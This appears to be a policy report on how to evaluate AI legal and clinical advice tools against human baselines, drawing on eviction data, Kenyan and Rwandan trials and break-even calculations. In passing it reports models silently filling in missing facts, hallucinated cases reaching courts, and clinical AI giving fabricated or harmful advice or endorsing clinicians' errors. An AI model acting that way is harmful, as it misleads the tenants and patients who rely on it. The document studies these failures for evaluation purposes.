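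The damage was also unrealistic. Few tenants misspell every second word, and none add descriptions of mountains to a question about rent. A more realistic distraction would be three paragraphs about the landlord's rudeness, which a model could more easily mistake for relevant information. Lou and Shin expect such material to do more harm than descriptions of scenery.

The experiment also didn't test what happens when users leave out important facts, which is probably the most serious problem. Lind (2026), in *The Throughline*, gives the example of someone who wants asylum and doesn't know that officials generally deny applications from people who have been in the country for more than a year. That person has no reason to mention when they arrived, but a good lawyer would ask. Other research that Lou and Shin cite found that models given an incomplete request filled in the missing details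 without saying so 41.1% of the time, though that research dates from 2025.

Current models can ask questions too, but this doesn't necessarily improve their advice. On Immigration Bench, models that asked more questions scored higher on fact-finding, but their legal guidance was no better. The civil test with NextLadder also allowed follow-up questions, with GPT-5 playing the person who needed help. This is closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam, but a simulated tenant may be more patient and coherent than someone who has just received an eviction notice.

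Giving people and software the same written inputs is fair in one sense, but it leaves out a skill that lawyers use with every client, asking follow-up questions. In the October Vals test, the lawyers and the AI products got the same written questions, and neither could get answers to follow-up questions. For a tool aimed at the public, evaluators should give both sides the same client instead of the same text. An actor could learn the facts of a case, tell the story badly, and reveal an important date only when asked for it.

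### Who notices the mistake

An AI's mistake harms someone only if nobody catches it in time. The rate that matters for users is therefore:

uncaught errors = errors the tool makes × share that the user fails to catch

Suppose an AI tool puts a serious error in 40% of the documents it drafts. If a lawyer catches three-quarters of these errors, 10% of the lawyer's documents will still contain one. If a tenant catches only one in eight, 35% of the tenant's documents will still contain one, the same rate as for the AI tool in the invented example. Testing the software alone would give 40%, which is too high for both groups.

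Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, distinguishes errors in a document from omissions. A reader can check an invented case or a misquoted statute against a database, but can find a missing defence only by redoing the work, because nothing in the text points to it. If a chatbot drafts an answer to an eviction claim and leaves out the landlord's failure to make repairs, the answer may still look good. A housing lawyer would probably think of repairs anyway, but a tenant may not know that they matter.

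Even professionals don't check AI output reliably. One database has logged more than 2,293 incidents in which AI hallucinations reached a court. Williams describes a law firm where a lawyer filed documents containing invented material despite a written policy requiring the firm's lawyers to verify AI output.

According to Williams, there appears to be no research on whether self-represented litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. New York's courts nonetheless adopted a model rule, in effect since June 2026, that individual judges can apply. It requires anyone who files an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases. The duty is the same whether or not the filer has legal training or access to a research database.

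Researchers could fairly easily measure how well lawyers and lay people catch AI errors. They could plant false statements and omissions in AI-drafted documents and ask both groups to find them. They should include correct documents, because a nervous user who deletes a valid defence is also making a mistake.

### What self-represented people already file

Court filings show how much people without lawyers already use AI. Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, an AI detector, as MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The percentages in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* imply that it flagged 2 from 2023, 7 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 from early 2026. The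 2026 share is 18%, but with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 23%.

Georgetown Law doubts the detector's accuracy. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for it didn't include legal text, and earlier research found that such tools often wrongly flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English. The detector's record before 2023 answers this fairly well, because it flagged only one in 800 complaints and should have flagged many more if it often mistook human writing for AI text. Georgetown also worries that paraphrasing can hide AI text from detectors. That is harder to dismiss, but it would mean that the true share is higher than 18%.

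Georgetown's argument about causes is stronger. The share of federal cases with self-represented litigants also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, when many people were short of money and before chatbots were available. Local events can also matter. In Vermont, filings by people without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024, and The Decoder attributes nearly all of the growth to petitions asking courts to order the federal immigration agency to act.

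But the rise is clearest in simpler cases, such as consumer credit disputes, where a chatbot would be most useful. Georgetown replies that these are also the cases poorer people tend to have, so a weak economy would produce the same pattern.

Cohen-Sasson also does not find that the new litigants are mostly people who couldn't afford a lawyer. The increase "does not map cleanly" onto the poorer groups that discussions of access to justice usually focus on. If some of these litigants could have hired a lawyer but chose a chatbot instead, having no help is the wrong baseline for them.

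The results of these cases are hard to interpret. Georgetown notes that, in Shah and Levy's data, self-represented people have been losing 6% less and settling 3% more since ChatGPT came out. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed a larger share of complaints that showed signs of AI than of those that didn't. Both could be true, because the first finding compares periods and the second compares people who filed in the same period. In both comparisons, the people and their cases may have differed in ways unrelated to AI.

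Self-represented plaintiffs in federal court lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Almost any tool could look harmless against that baseline, because it could cause few additional losses. But someone with a hopeless claim can still be worse off for filing it if they pay a fee and spend a year on the case.

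Other people bear some of the burden too. *Pro Se Automation*, a version of Shah and Levy's study, reports that the number of docket entries per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% higher in 2025 than before AI. Part of the increase comes from there being more cases. Judges have to read these documents and opponents have to answer them, whether or not they contain errors.

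None of these studies gives an error rate, which would again require someone to read the files.

### Lawyers and legal aid staff who use AI

AI may also help poor clients indirectly, by helping the people who already represent them. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes a study by law professors J.J. Prescott and Patrick Barry and their colleagues in which certain AI tools made legal work more efficient and in some cases improved accuracy and reasoning. Prescott said that not every model helped in every respect, but that people were mostly no worse off for using one.

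For an overloaded office, saving time may matter more than a better score on each task. Suppose a defender spends ten hours on a case, four of them on research and drafting. A tool that halves those four hours frees two hours to visit the client or look for a witness. A test that grades only the written work would miss that benefit, as well as the harm if the office responded by giving the defender more cases.

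The average gain can also hide which lawyers improved. If the weakest lawyers improve most, the tool narrows the gap between clients with good and bad lawyers, but if only the best lawyers know how to use it, the gap widens. Trials should report results separately for lawyers who did badly without the tool. Low scores on one task are partly bad luck, so the lowest scorers will tend to do better on the next task anyway. To avoid mistaking this for an effect of AI, researchers need a control group of equally low scorers who don't get the tool.

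Lawyers who never use AI are also becoming a less realistic baseline. The share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, according to surveys that Williams cites. In Illinois, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use in 2024, while 74% reported some use a year later. The Vals lawyers had to work without generative AI, which made sense for a clean comparison in 2025. Someone deciding today whether a chatbot could replace a legal aid lawyer should compare the chatbot with a lawyer who has a similar tool.

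### A trial with the same users

Most of these problems get smaller when researchers test the tool with the people who would use it. A county could take tenants whom the local legal aid office has turned away and randomly give some of them free access to an AI tool. The others could do whatever they would have done anyway, including asking an ordinary chatbot. Reviewers who don't know which group a tenant belonged to would read every court file and count the cases with at least one serious mistake. That count would reflect the effects of tenants describing their cases badly, catching errors themselves, or ignoring the tool.

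The number of tenants the study needs depends on how large a difference the county hopes to detect. If tenants made serious errors in 60% of cases without the tool and 35% with it, about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. If the rates were 40% and 35%, the county would need nearly 1,500 in each group.

Low use of the tool also makes a trial more expensive. If only half of the tenants with access used it, and nobody in the other group did, the 25-point difference would shrink to 12.5 points, and each group would need about 250 people. The county could run a smaller trial by testing the tool on a task that people often get wrong, such as answering the claim on time.

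A short-term measure like that can also produce results while the model is still available. Vendors replace their models every few months, so a trial that waits two years for final judgments would evaluate a product that nobody can buy any more. The county can learn within weeks whether a tenant filed a proper answer before the deadline. It should record the exact model version and, when the vendor changes it, repeat at least the cheaper tests on stored cases before assuming that the old error rate still applies.

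## Trials of medical AI against local clinicians

Researchers in Kenya have run a trial much like one a county could run for tenants. They gave an AI tool to half the clinicians in a network of clinics, left the other half to work as before, and followed the patients. Physicians also graded the care, so the clinicians using AI can be compared both with those working without it and with the physicians' standards.

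A *usual-care control* is a comparison group that gets the care people ordinarily get, so it measures the actual alternative. An *expert reference standard* is specialists' judgement of what good care would have been, which is closer to the competent professional baseline. A tool can do well against either one and poorly against the other.

The two standards differ widely where doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe on their own, provide much of the primary care. One said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. Rwanda relies on about 60,000 community health workers, who often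 have no formal clinical training.

### A randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinical officer's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a critical concern, but the officer still makes the decision.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The control group used the same electronic record system with the AI feature switched off, so the record system couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients because an officer could apply what they learned from the tool in one visit to the next.

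The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. A panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

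Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the estimate leaned the other way. In this table, an odds ratio below 1 means that the result was less common with AI:

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
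| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The AI clearly improved the notes, which the physicians graded for a sample of 2,000 visits. Its effect on treatment failure is uncertain, with the trial's estimates ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

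NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was an adjusted figure and wasn't statistically significant. Before adjustment, the AI group had slightly more failures. The results probably reversed because the two groups were split differently between clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the clinic. Adjusting for this makes sense, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one that also appears in the raw counts.

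The trial also had little chance of detecting a modest benefit. Its designers planned for a tool that would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### Harmful advice, and who acted on it

Patients had 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. The trial still can't rule out serious harm, because the interval for death or hospital admission runs from a 70% reduction in the odds to a 94% increase. The University of Birmingham called the tool safe in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but the trial's researchers warn in their discussion against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

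The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. The physicians thought the officer's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

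In a separate study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found fabricated or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the AI's responses. In one, the model expanded "FGC" to "female genital circumcision" when the officer had meant "fair general condition".

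The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the responses (95% interval 6.5% to 9.3%) and safety concerns in 37% of the notes that officers had written before asking the AI. This roughly fivefold difference doesn't measure how much safer the AI was, because the officers' notes were unfinished when they asked for advice and the AI had those notes to build on. Officers may also have asked for advice mainly about difficult patients. The study had no control group of visits without AI, so it can't show how often care would have been unsafe without the tool.

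Officers seemed to act on the AI's bad advice more readily than on its good advice. At least part of the AI's harmful advice ended up in the final record in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Its advice led officers to remove or reduce a risk in only 118 of the 547 cases (22%) where their first notes raised a safety concern. This comparison probably overstates how easily the AI misled officers. In many of the responses that reviewers classed as major safety concerns, the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes, so the officer could follow its advice by leaving the notes unchanged. Reviews of the patients' later records found no resulting harm.

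### Fewer rated errors without clearly healthier patients

A larger study at Penda shows how much grades of care can differ from patients' health outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from early 2025, when half of Penda's clinical officers, chosen at random, had the same kind of automatic tool that the later trial tested. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

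The study's figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 4.3% of the group without AI were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of the AI group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

Many fevers and coughs get better whatever the clinician prescribes, which is one reason so many errors can lead to so few bad outcomes. Patients may also judge their care by something other than its quality. Patients who got inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care outside Penda than those who got only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they received the medicine they felt they needed.

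The graders also saw only the written record, and *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) points out that such reviewers can't account for anything the clinician missed or chose not to write down. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the Penda study their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be better documentation of the same care. The trial's physicians also graded notes, so its odds ratios of about 1.7 have the same weakness.

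The study also shows that a tool's effect depends heavily on how an employer introduces it. In the first month, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then coached its officers and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and the reduction grew to 13%. The later trial added no such incentives. OpenAI funded the earlier study and some of its staff co-authored it, so the later, independent trial deserves more weight.

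### Models against doctors in Rwanda

Two other studies compared AI models with clinicians by giving both the same written questions. In Rwanda, 101 community health workers recorded questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language, about typical patients. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) kept 5,609 of these and collected answers from five models, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses. Senior doctors graded the answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria, using a five-point scale. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the graders couldn't agree.

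In English, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. The weakest model, Meditron-70B, scored 3.99. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, so the general practitioners averaged about 3.7. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron-70B produced nothing usable. The other models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English but still beat the clinicians.

Part of the gap reflects how much each side wrote. The clinicians did worst on including important information, where general practitioners scored 3.38, compared with 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content. The clinicians earned a fixed fee per answer, $5.43 for a general practitioner, so, like Philadelphia's appointed lawyers, they earned nothing more for extra work.

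Health workers also didn't have these general practitioners and nurses to turn to. Rutunda and colleagues asked the clinicians to answer as if they worked for an advice service for health workers, but no such service existed. Without AI, a health worker would mostly rely on their own judgement, which nobody graded. The researchers could have tried to grade it, because they had asked health workers to include what they had done or recommended for the patient.

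*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) proposes a study that would record 800 real consultations in Rwanda. An expert panel would judge both the health worker's decisions and a model's, mainly on whether to refer the patient. This would compare the model with the people who would use it, and test it on ordinary conversations instead of carefully prepared questions.

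### Models against doctors in Kenya

The Kenyan benchmark used 507 written cases, or vignettes, from a larger set that nurses had composed. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors. Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience graded the answers without being told who or what had written them. These are some of the average scores, with 5 as the best:

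| Criterion | Local doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Omits nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Avoids unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

These gaps are large even though the researchers had removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors from the full set, which should have raised the doctors' scores. But more than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. These doctors are a realistic baseline for a nurse who can phone a junior doctor, but not for one who would otherwise call an experienced physician.

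The doctors and the models also had different instructions. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and could assume that the nurse knew the basics. The researchers told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' answers had a median of 100 words, which a busy nurse might well prefer, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. The graders could therefore probably often guess which were which. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that the tasks weren't directly equivalent.

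### Whether the verdict changes with the standard

| Study | Against local clinicians | By specialists' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Better notes, no clear change in treatment failure | 4.2% of reviewed red-alert advice unsafe or inappropriate |
| Earlier Penda study (Korom and colleagues) | 13% fewer treatment errors | Treatment errors in about 49% of visits even with AI |
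| Safety study (Agweyu and colleagues) | No control group | Potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of responses |
| Rwandan benchmark (Rutunda and colleagues) | Gemini-2 ahead of general practitioners by 0.83 points | Best model scored 4.56 out of 5 in English |
| Kenyan benchmark (Mwaniki and colleagues) | Models ahead on 9 of 11 criteria | Models averaged above 4 on all criteria |

The choice of standard changes the verdict most in the earlier Penda study. The tool improved on existing care, but a regulator who allowed treatment errors in at most 10% of visits would still reject care given with the tool, and care without it would exceed that limit by more. In the two benchmarks, the leading models do well by both standards, at least on paper.

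The specialists graded answers but didn't write any, so nobody knows what they would have scored. A model's score of 4.56 therefore doesn't show that it is nearly as good as a specialist. The researchers could have tested this by mixing some specialists' answers in with the others.

Specialists also disagree with one another. Korom and colleagues had two physicians grade about a quarter of the rated visits and measured how often they agreed that there was a treatment error. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement in the Kenyan benchmark was also mostly weak. An error rate of 49% may therefore reflect the graders' strictness as much as the quality of care. The comparison between the two groups of officers is more reliable, because the same panel graded both and a strict grader would mark down both.

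### Lessons for testing legal tools

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists three common comparisons: clinicians against AI, clinicians with AI against clinicians without it, and AI alone against AI with clinicians. The Kenyan trial only compared clinicians with and without AI. The closest legal counterpart is an AI tool for legal aid staff, who can reject bad advice. The trial is much weaker evidence about a chatbot for tenants, who have no professional to catch its mistakes.

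Penda's usual care was also probably better than that of most Kenyan clinics. Before adopting AI, Penda had used software reminders and other measures to raise compliance with clinical guidelines from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. A tool that adds little at Penda might add more in a poorly supported rural clinic, or it might fail there because the clinic lacks the drugs and tests the tool recommends.

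Evaluators need both a usual-care control and expert grading. The control shows whether people are better off with the tool than without it, but not whether their care is good enough. It also can't show whether a poor country's usual care is a fair comparison, which is a question of justice. Expert grading shows how far the care still falls short. A trial can report both at little extra cost by having experts grade a random sample of cases from each group.

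Choosing an outcome may be easier in law than in medicine. Only about 2% of the Kenyan patients had a treatment failure, so even a trial of nearly 10,000 people was inconclusive. Bad outcomes were far more common among the tenants in the Manhattan lottery. Researchers testing legal tools therefore have less reason to settle for graded answers and could count how many people avoid a judgment or keep their homes.

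The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and would probably give less harmful advice, but a better model helps little if people ignore its advice. In the safety study, officers carried on with a risky plan in 362 visits despite helpful advice from the AI.

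## Calculating whether users gain or lose

Suppose 1,000 people use the AI tool from the invented example. Without it, 700 of them would have had no lawyer. For the other 300, the tool replaces an overloaded lawyer, so the displacement share is 30%. A real calculation would use error rates from case files and trials, but the arithmetic would be the same.

| Users | Serious errors without the AI | Serious errors with the AI | Change |
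|---|---|---|---|
| 700 who would have had no lawyer | 420 | 245 | 175 fewer |
| 300 who would have had an overloaded lawyer | 75 | 105 | 30 more |
| All 1,000 | 495 | 350 | 145 fewer |

A company could truthfully report that its tool cut serious errors by 29%, but nobody could tell from that total that the people who lost a lawyer now suffer 40% more of them.

The figures for each group are also net. Among the 300 people who lost a lawyer, at least 30 suffer a serious error they would have avoided with a lawyer. If the tool and the lawyers made errors in entirely different cases, that number would be 105, and another 75 people would escape an error their lawyer would have made.

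### The break-even displacement share

The more users who would otherwise have had a lawyer, the smaller the overall benefit. Let d be the displacement share, and let eN, eA and eL be the error rates with no lawyer, with the AI and with the displaced lawyer. The tool lowers the error rate by eN − eA for people without a lawyer and raises it by eA − eL for people who lose one. The two effects cancel out when:

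(1 − d)(eN − eA) = d(eA − eL)

Solving for d gives the break-even displacement share:

d* = (eN − eA) / (eN − eL)

In the example, this is 0.25 / 0.35, or about 71%. The tool reduces total serious errors only if the displacement share is below that. The formula is useful only when the AI's error rate lies between that of the overloaded lawyers and that of people on their own. If the AI makes fewer errors than the lawyers, it helps both groups at any displacement share, and if it makes more than people on their own, it harms both.

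A displacement share just below break-even may still be unacceptable. At 70%, the tool would reduce total errors by only five per 1,000 users, while the 700 who lost a lawyer would suffer 70 more errors.

The result also depends heavily on the AI's error rate:

| AI's serious error rate | Break-even displacement share | Serious errors among the same 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 300 |
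| 35% | 71% | 350 |
| 40% | 57% | 400 |
| 45% | 43% | 450 |
| 50% | 29% | 500 |
| 55% | 14% | 550 |

At an error rate of 50%, the 1,000 users suffer five more errors than they would without the tool. The rate could plausibly rise from 35% to 50% in practice if the 35% came from a test with tidy questions. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models' accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when a request left out necessary information.

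Small differences in wording can matter too. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes auditors asking the city's chatbot about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and getting no useful answer. When they moved "kid" to the end, they got a detailed one. The auditors warned that such problems may most affect people with learning disabilities or limited English. A current model would probably handle the original wording.

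### How many users would otherwise have had a lawyer

In Los Angeles County's 2023 eviction cases, about 14% of tenants had a lawyer, according to Stanford University (2026). If a tool's users were typical of these tenants, its displacement share could not be much above 14%, even if every user who had a lawyer switched to the tool. At that share, and with the human error rates in the example, a tool that made serious errors in half of its cases would still reduce the total number of serious errors.

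The pool of people who could lose a human helper is much larger in England and Wales. The Legal Services Board (2026) reports that about 32% of adults there with a legal problem get no professional support, so about 68% get some. If everyone in that 68% replaced their professional support with the tool, the displacement share would be close to the 71% break-even point. But these figures cover all kinds of legal problems, and the helpers might have a very different error rate from the overloaded lawyers in the example.

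Most people don't seem to use chatbots that way. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, 1,428 of whom had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of these, 233 had asked a chatbot about it, and only 6% of that group had relied only on the chatbot. The chatbot users used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Some used the chatbot to check their solicitor's work.

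Chatbot users were less likely than non-users to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%). If the whole gap came from people choosing a chatbot over a solicitor, about 11% of chatbot users would otherwise have seen a solicitor. The true figure could be lower, because chatbot users were younger and may have had different problems. It could also be higher, because people who consult so many sources might have been unusually likely to see a solicitor without chatbots. The formula also leaves out people who use both a chatbot and a solicitor. The 35% rate for people relying on the AI doesn't apply to them, because they still have a lawyer.

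American federal court records show no clear sign that AI is displacing lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, a rise of 54.7%, while represented filings fell by about 1,020, or 3.2%. Even if all the missing represented cases had become self-represented, they would account for less than half of the increase. The fall may also have nothing to do with AI, since filings of both kinds rose in civil rights cases, and the fall in represented cases in the "other statutory" category began before ChatGPT.

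The measured change also depends on the starting year. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, found that self-represented cases rose by 86% and represented cases by 21% between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. Measured from 2019, represented cases fell by 3%. Household spending on legal services was already 8.9% above its earlier trend in 2022 and was 12.1% above it in 2025. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such totals can't show what legal help the new self-represented litigants would otherwise have bought.

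Their economic model shows why self-representation can rise without an equal fall in the number of people who hire lawyers. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or give up. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone acting alone wins 30% of the time and spends effort worth $1,500 on the paperwork. Acting alone is the best choice for claims worth between $5,000 and about $11,700. If AI halves the effort, the range becomes $2,500 to about $14,200. Of the people who now act alone because of AI, those with claims above $11,700 would have hired a lawyer, and those with claims below $5,000 would have given up.

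People who would have given up without AI need a separate baseline. The 60% error rate doesn't describe them because they would never have gone to court, but they might have abandoned a good claim. A fair calculation would count both the good claims they now win and the money they waste on bad ones.

Fee waivers offer some evidence about which plaintiffs can pay. According to Cohen-Sasson, the share of self-represented federal plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. If those shares apply to the quarterly filings, people without a waiver account for about three-quarters of the increase. But someone who can pay a $405 filing fee may still be unable to afford a lawyer.

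AI may be less likely to displace lawyers where people can easily afford them. Zhang and colleagues found that in federal appeals over Social Security benefits, where the law caps representatives' fees, the share of people representing themselves fell from an average of 6.4% before ChatGPT to 4.0% in 2025. A regulator therefore needs a displacement share specific to the kind of case it is assessing.

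### Errors that do more harm than others

So far, every serious error has counted equally. But legal aid offices and courts may give lawyers to the people with the most to lose, so an error in the displaced group could do more harm. Let w be the number of errors in the no-lawyer group that do as much harm as one error in the displaced group. The tool's benefit disappears when:

w = (1 − d)(eN − eA) / d(eA − eL)

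With the AI at 35% and a displacement share of 30%, this is 175 / 30, or about 5.8, so errors in the displaced group would have to count nearly six times as much to cancel the gain. Losing a home could easily do more than six times as much harm as losing a $1,000 deposit. At a displacement share of 50%, a weight of 2.5 would cancel the gain.

The AI's mistakes may also be worse than the human mistakes they replace. The tool cuts the number of errors from 495 to 350, so its users would be worse off overall if its average error did more than 1.41 times as much harm as the average human error. This could happen if most of the errors people made on their own were weak filings, while the tool's errors sometimes caused them to miss a hearing.

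Nobody can measure these weights exactly, but an evaluator can calculate the weight at which the verdict changes and ask judges, lawyers and former tenants whether the real weight is likely to be higher. A tool deserves much more suspicion if the verdict on it changes at a weight of 1.2 than if it changes at 20.

### How uncertain the answer is

An error rate measured on a sample of cases is partly a matter of luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n cases is:

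1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 35% measured on 200 cases, the margin is about 6.6 percentage points either way, so the tool's true rate could be from 28.4% to 41.6%. The break-even displacement share then ranges from about 90% down to 53%. A displacement share of 30% is well below this range, but 60% falls within it.

The human rates are uncertain too. If evaluators measured all three rates on separate samples of 200 cases, the estimated benefit of 145 fewer errors per 1,000 users would have a margin of error of about 83. The tool would still very probably reduce total errors, but the reduction could be anywhere from about 62 to 228 per 1,000 users.

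Settling a very close result would take an unreasonable amount of data. If the AI's error rate is 50%, the difference between 500 errors and 495 is half a percentage point. Narrowing the margin of error on the AI's rate alone to half a point would take about 38,000 cases. It would be more sensible to treat the result as a tie and look at which group gains and which loses.

The margin also assumes that the evaluators tested the right thing, and a larger sample won't correct the error if they didn't. The agency that ran New York City's chatbot said the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate. The New York City Comptroller found that the agency had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded rather than the number of questions people had asked. With all the questions counted, accuracy for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%.

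Using another AI model as the grader can also make a tool look better than it is. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models judging answers to multiple-choice questions overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Human reviewers should therefore grade at least a sample of the answers.

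### Giving the tool to the lawyers

Comparing the tool only with no AI leaves out better ways of using it. The same 1,000 people could keep whatever lawyers they have, and those lawyers could use AI. For illustration, the table uses a serious error rate of 20% of cases for lawyers with AI, a fifth lower than the 25% for lawyers without it.

| Policy | Errors among the 700 | Errors among the 300 | Total |
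|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 420 | 75 | 495 |
| Only the lawyers use AI | 420 | 60 | 480 |
| AI for everyone, replacing the lawyers | 245 | 105 | 350 |
| AI only for people without a lawyer | 245 | 75 | 320 |
| AI for people without a lawyer and for the lawyers | 245 | 60 | 305 |

Replacing the lawyers with the tool causes fewer errors than using no AI, but 30 more than giving the tool only to people who have no lawyer. An office that wants to replace its lawyers can't count the 175 errors prevented among people without lawyers as a benefit of the replacement, because it could prevent those errors and keep its lawyers.

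The best evidence for how much the lawyers would improve comes from checking documents in debt claims, which the Los Angeles Superior Court and Stanford researchers are working on using AI to do. In preliminary evaluations, human reviewers with AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time than those without it, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). If lawyers improved by as much, the last total in the table would fall to about 280. That would be optimistic, because checking documents is only a small part of defending someone, and the clinicians in Kenya often ignored good advice from their AI tool.

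An office could instead use the time saved to take more clients. Suppose its lawyers kept their 25% error rate but could represent 400 of the 1,000 people instead of 300. With the other 600 using the tool, the total would be 310, almost as low as if the lawyers had used the time to make fewer errors. The better use of the time depends on how overloaded the lawyers are to begin with.

### When the opponent has the same tool

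Fewer errors don't always lead to better results in court, because the outcome also depends on the other side. In a rough model, a tenant's chance of winning is the strength of the tenant's side divided by the combined strength of both sides. A tenant with strength 1 against a landlord with strength 3 wins 25% of the time. If an AI tool doubles the tenant's strength, the chance rises to 40%. If the landlord also gets the tool and doubles in strength, the tenant's chance falls back to 25%.

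A landlord who already has a lawyer may gain less from the tool than a tenant without one. If the tool raised the landlord's strength only from 3 to 4, the tenant would win about 33% of the time and keep a little over half of the gain. In the Los Angeles cases, nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers.

Landlords already have tools of their own. In *The AI Arms Race Is Coming for Tenants*, Nori lists four products that automate eviction filings, whose makers promise landlords faster processing and fewer errors. The piece advocates that legal aid organisations adopt AI, but its concern is reasonable. Some tenants win because of landlords' paperwork mistakes, and they could lose that defence however good their own tool is.

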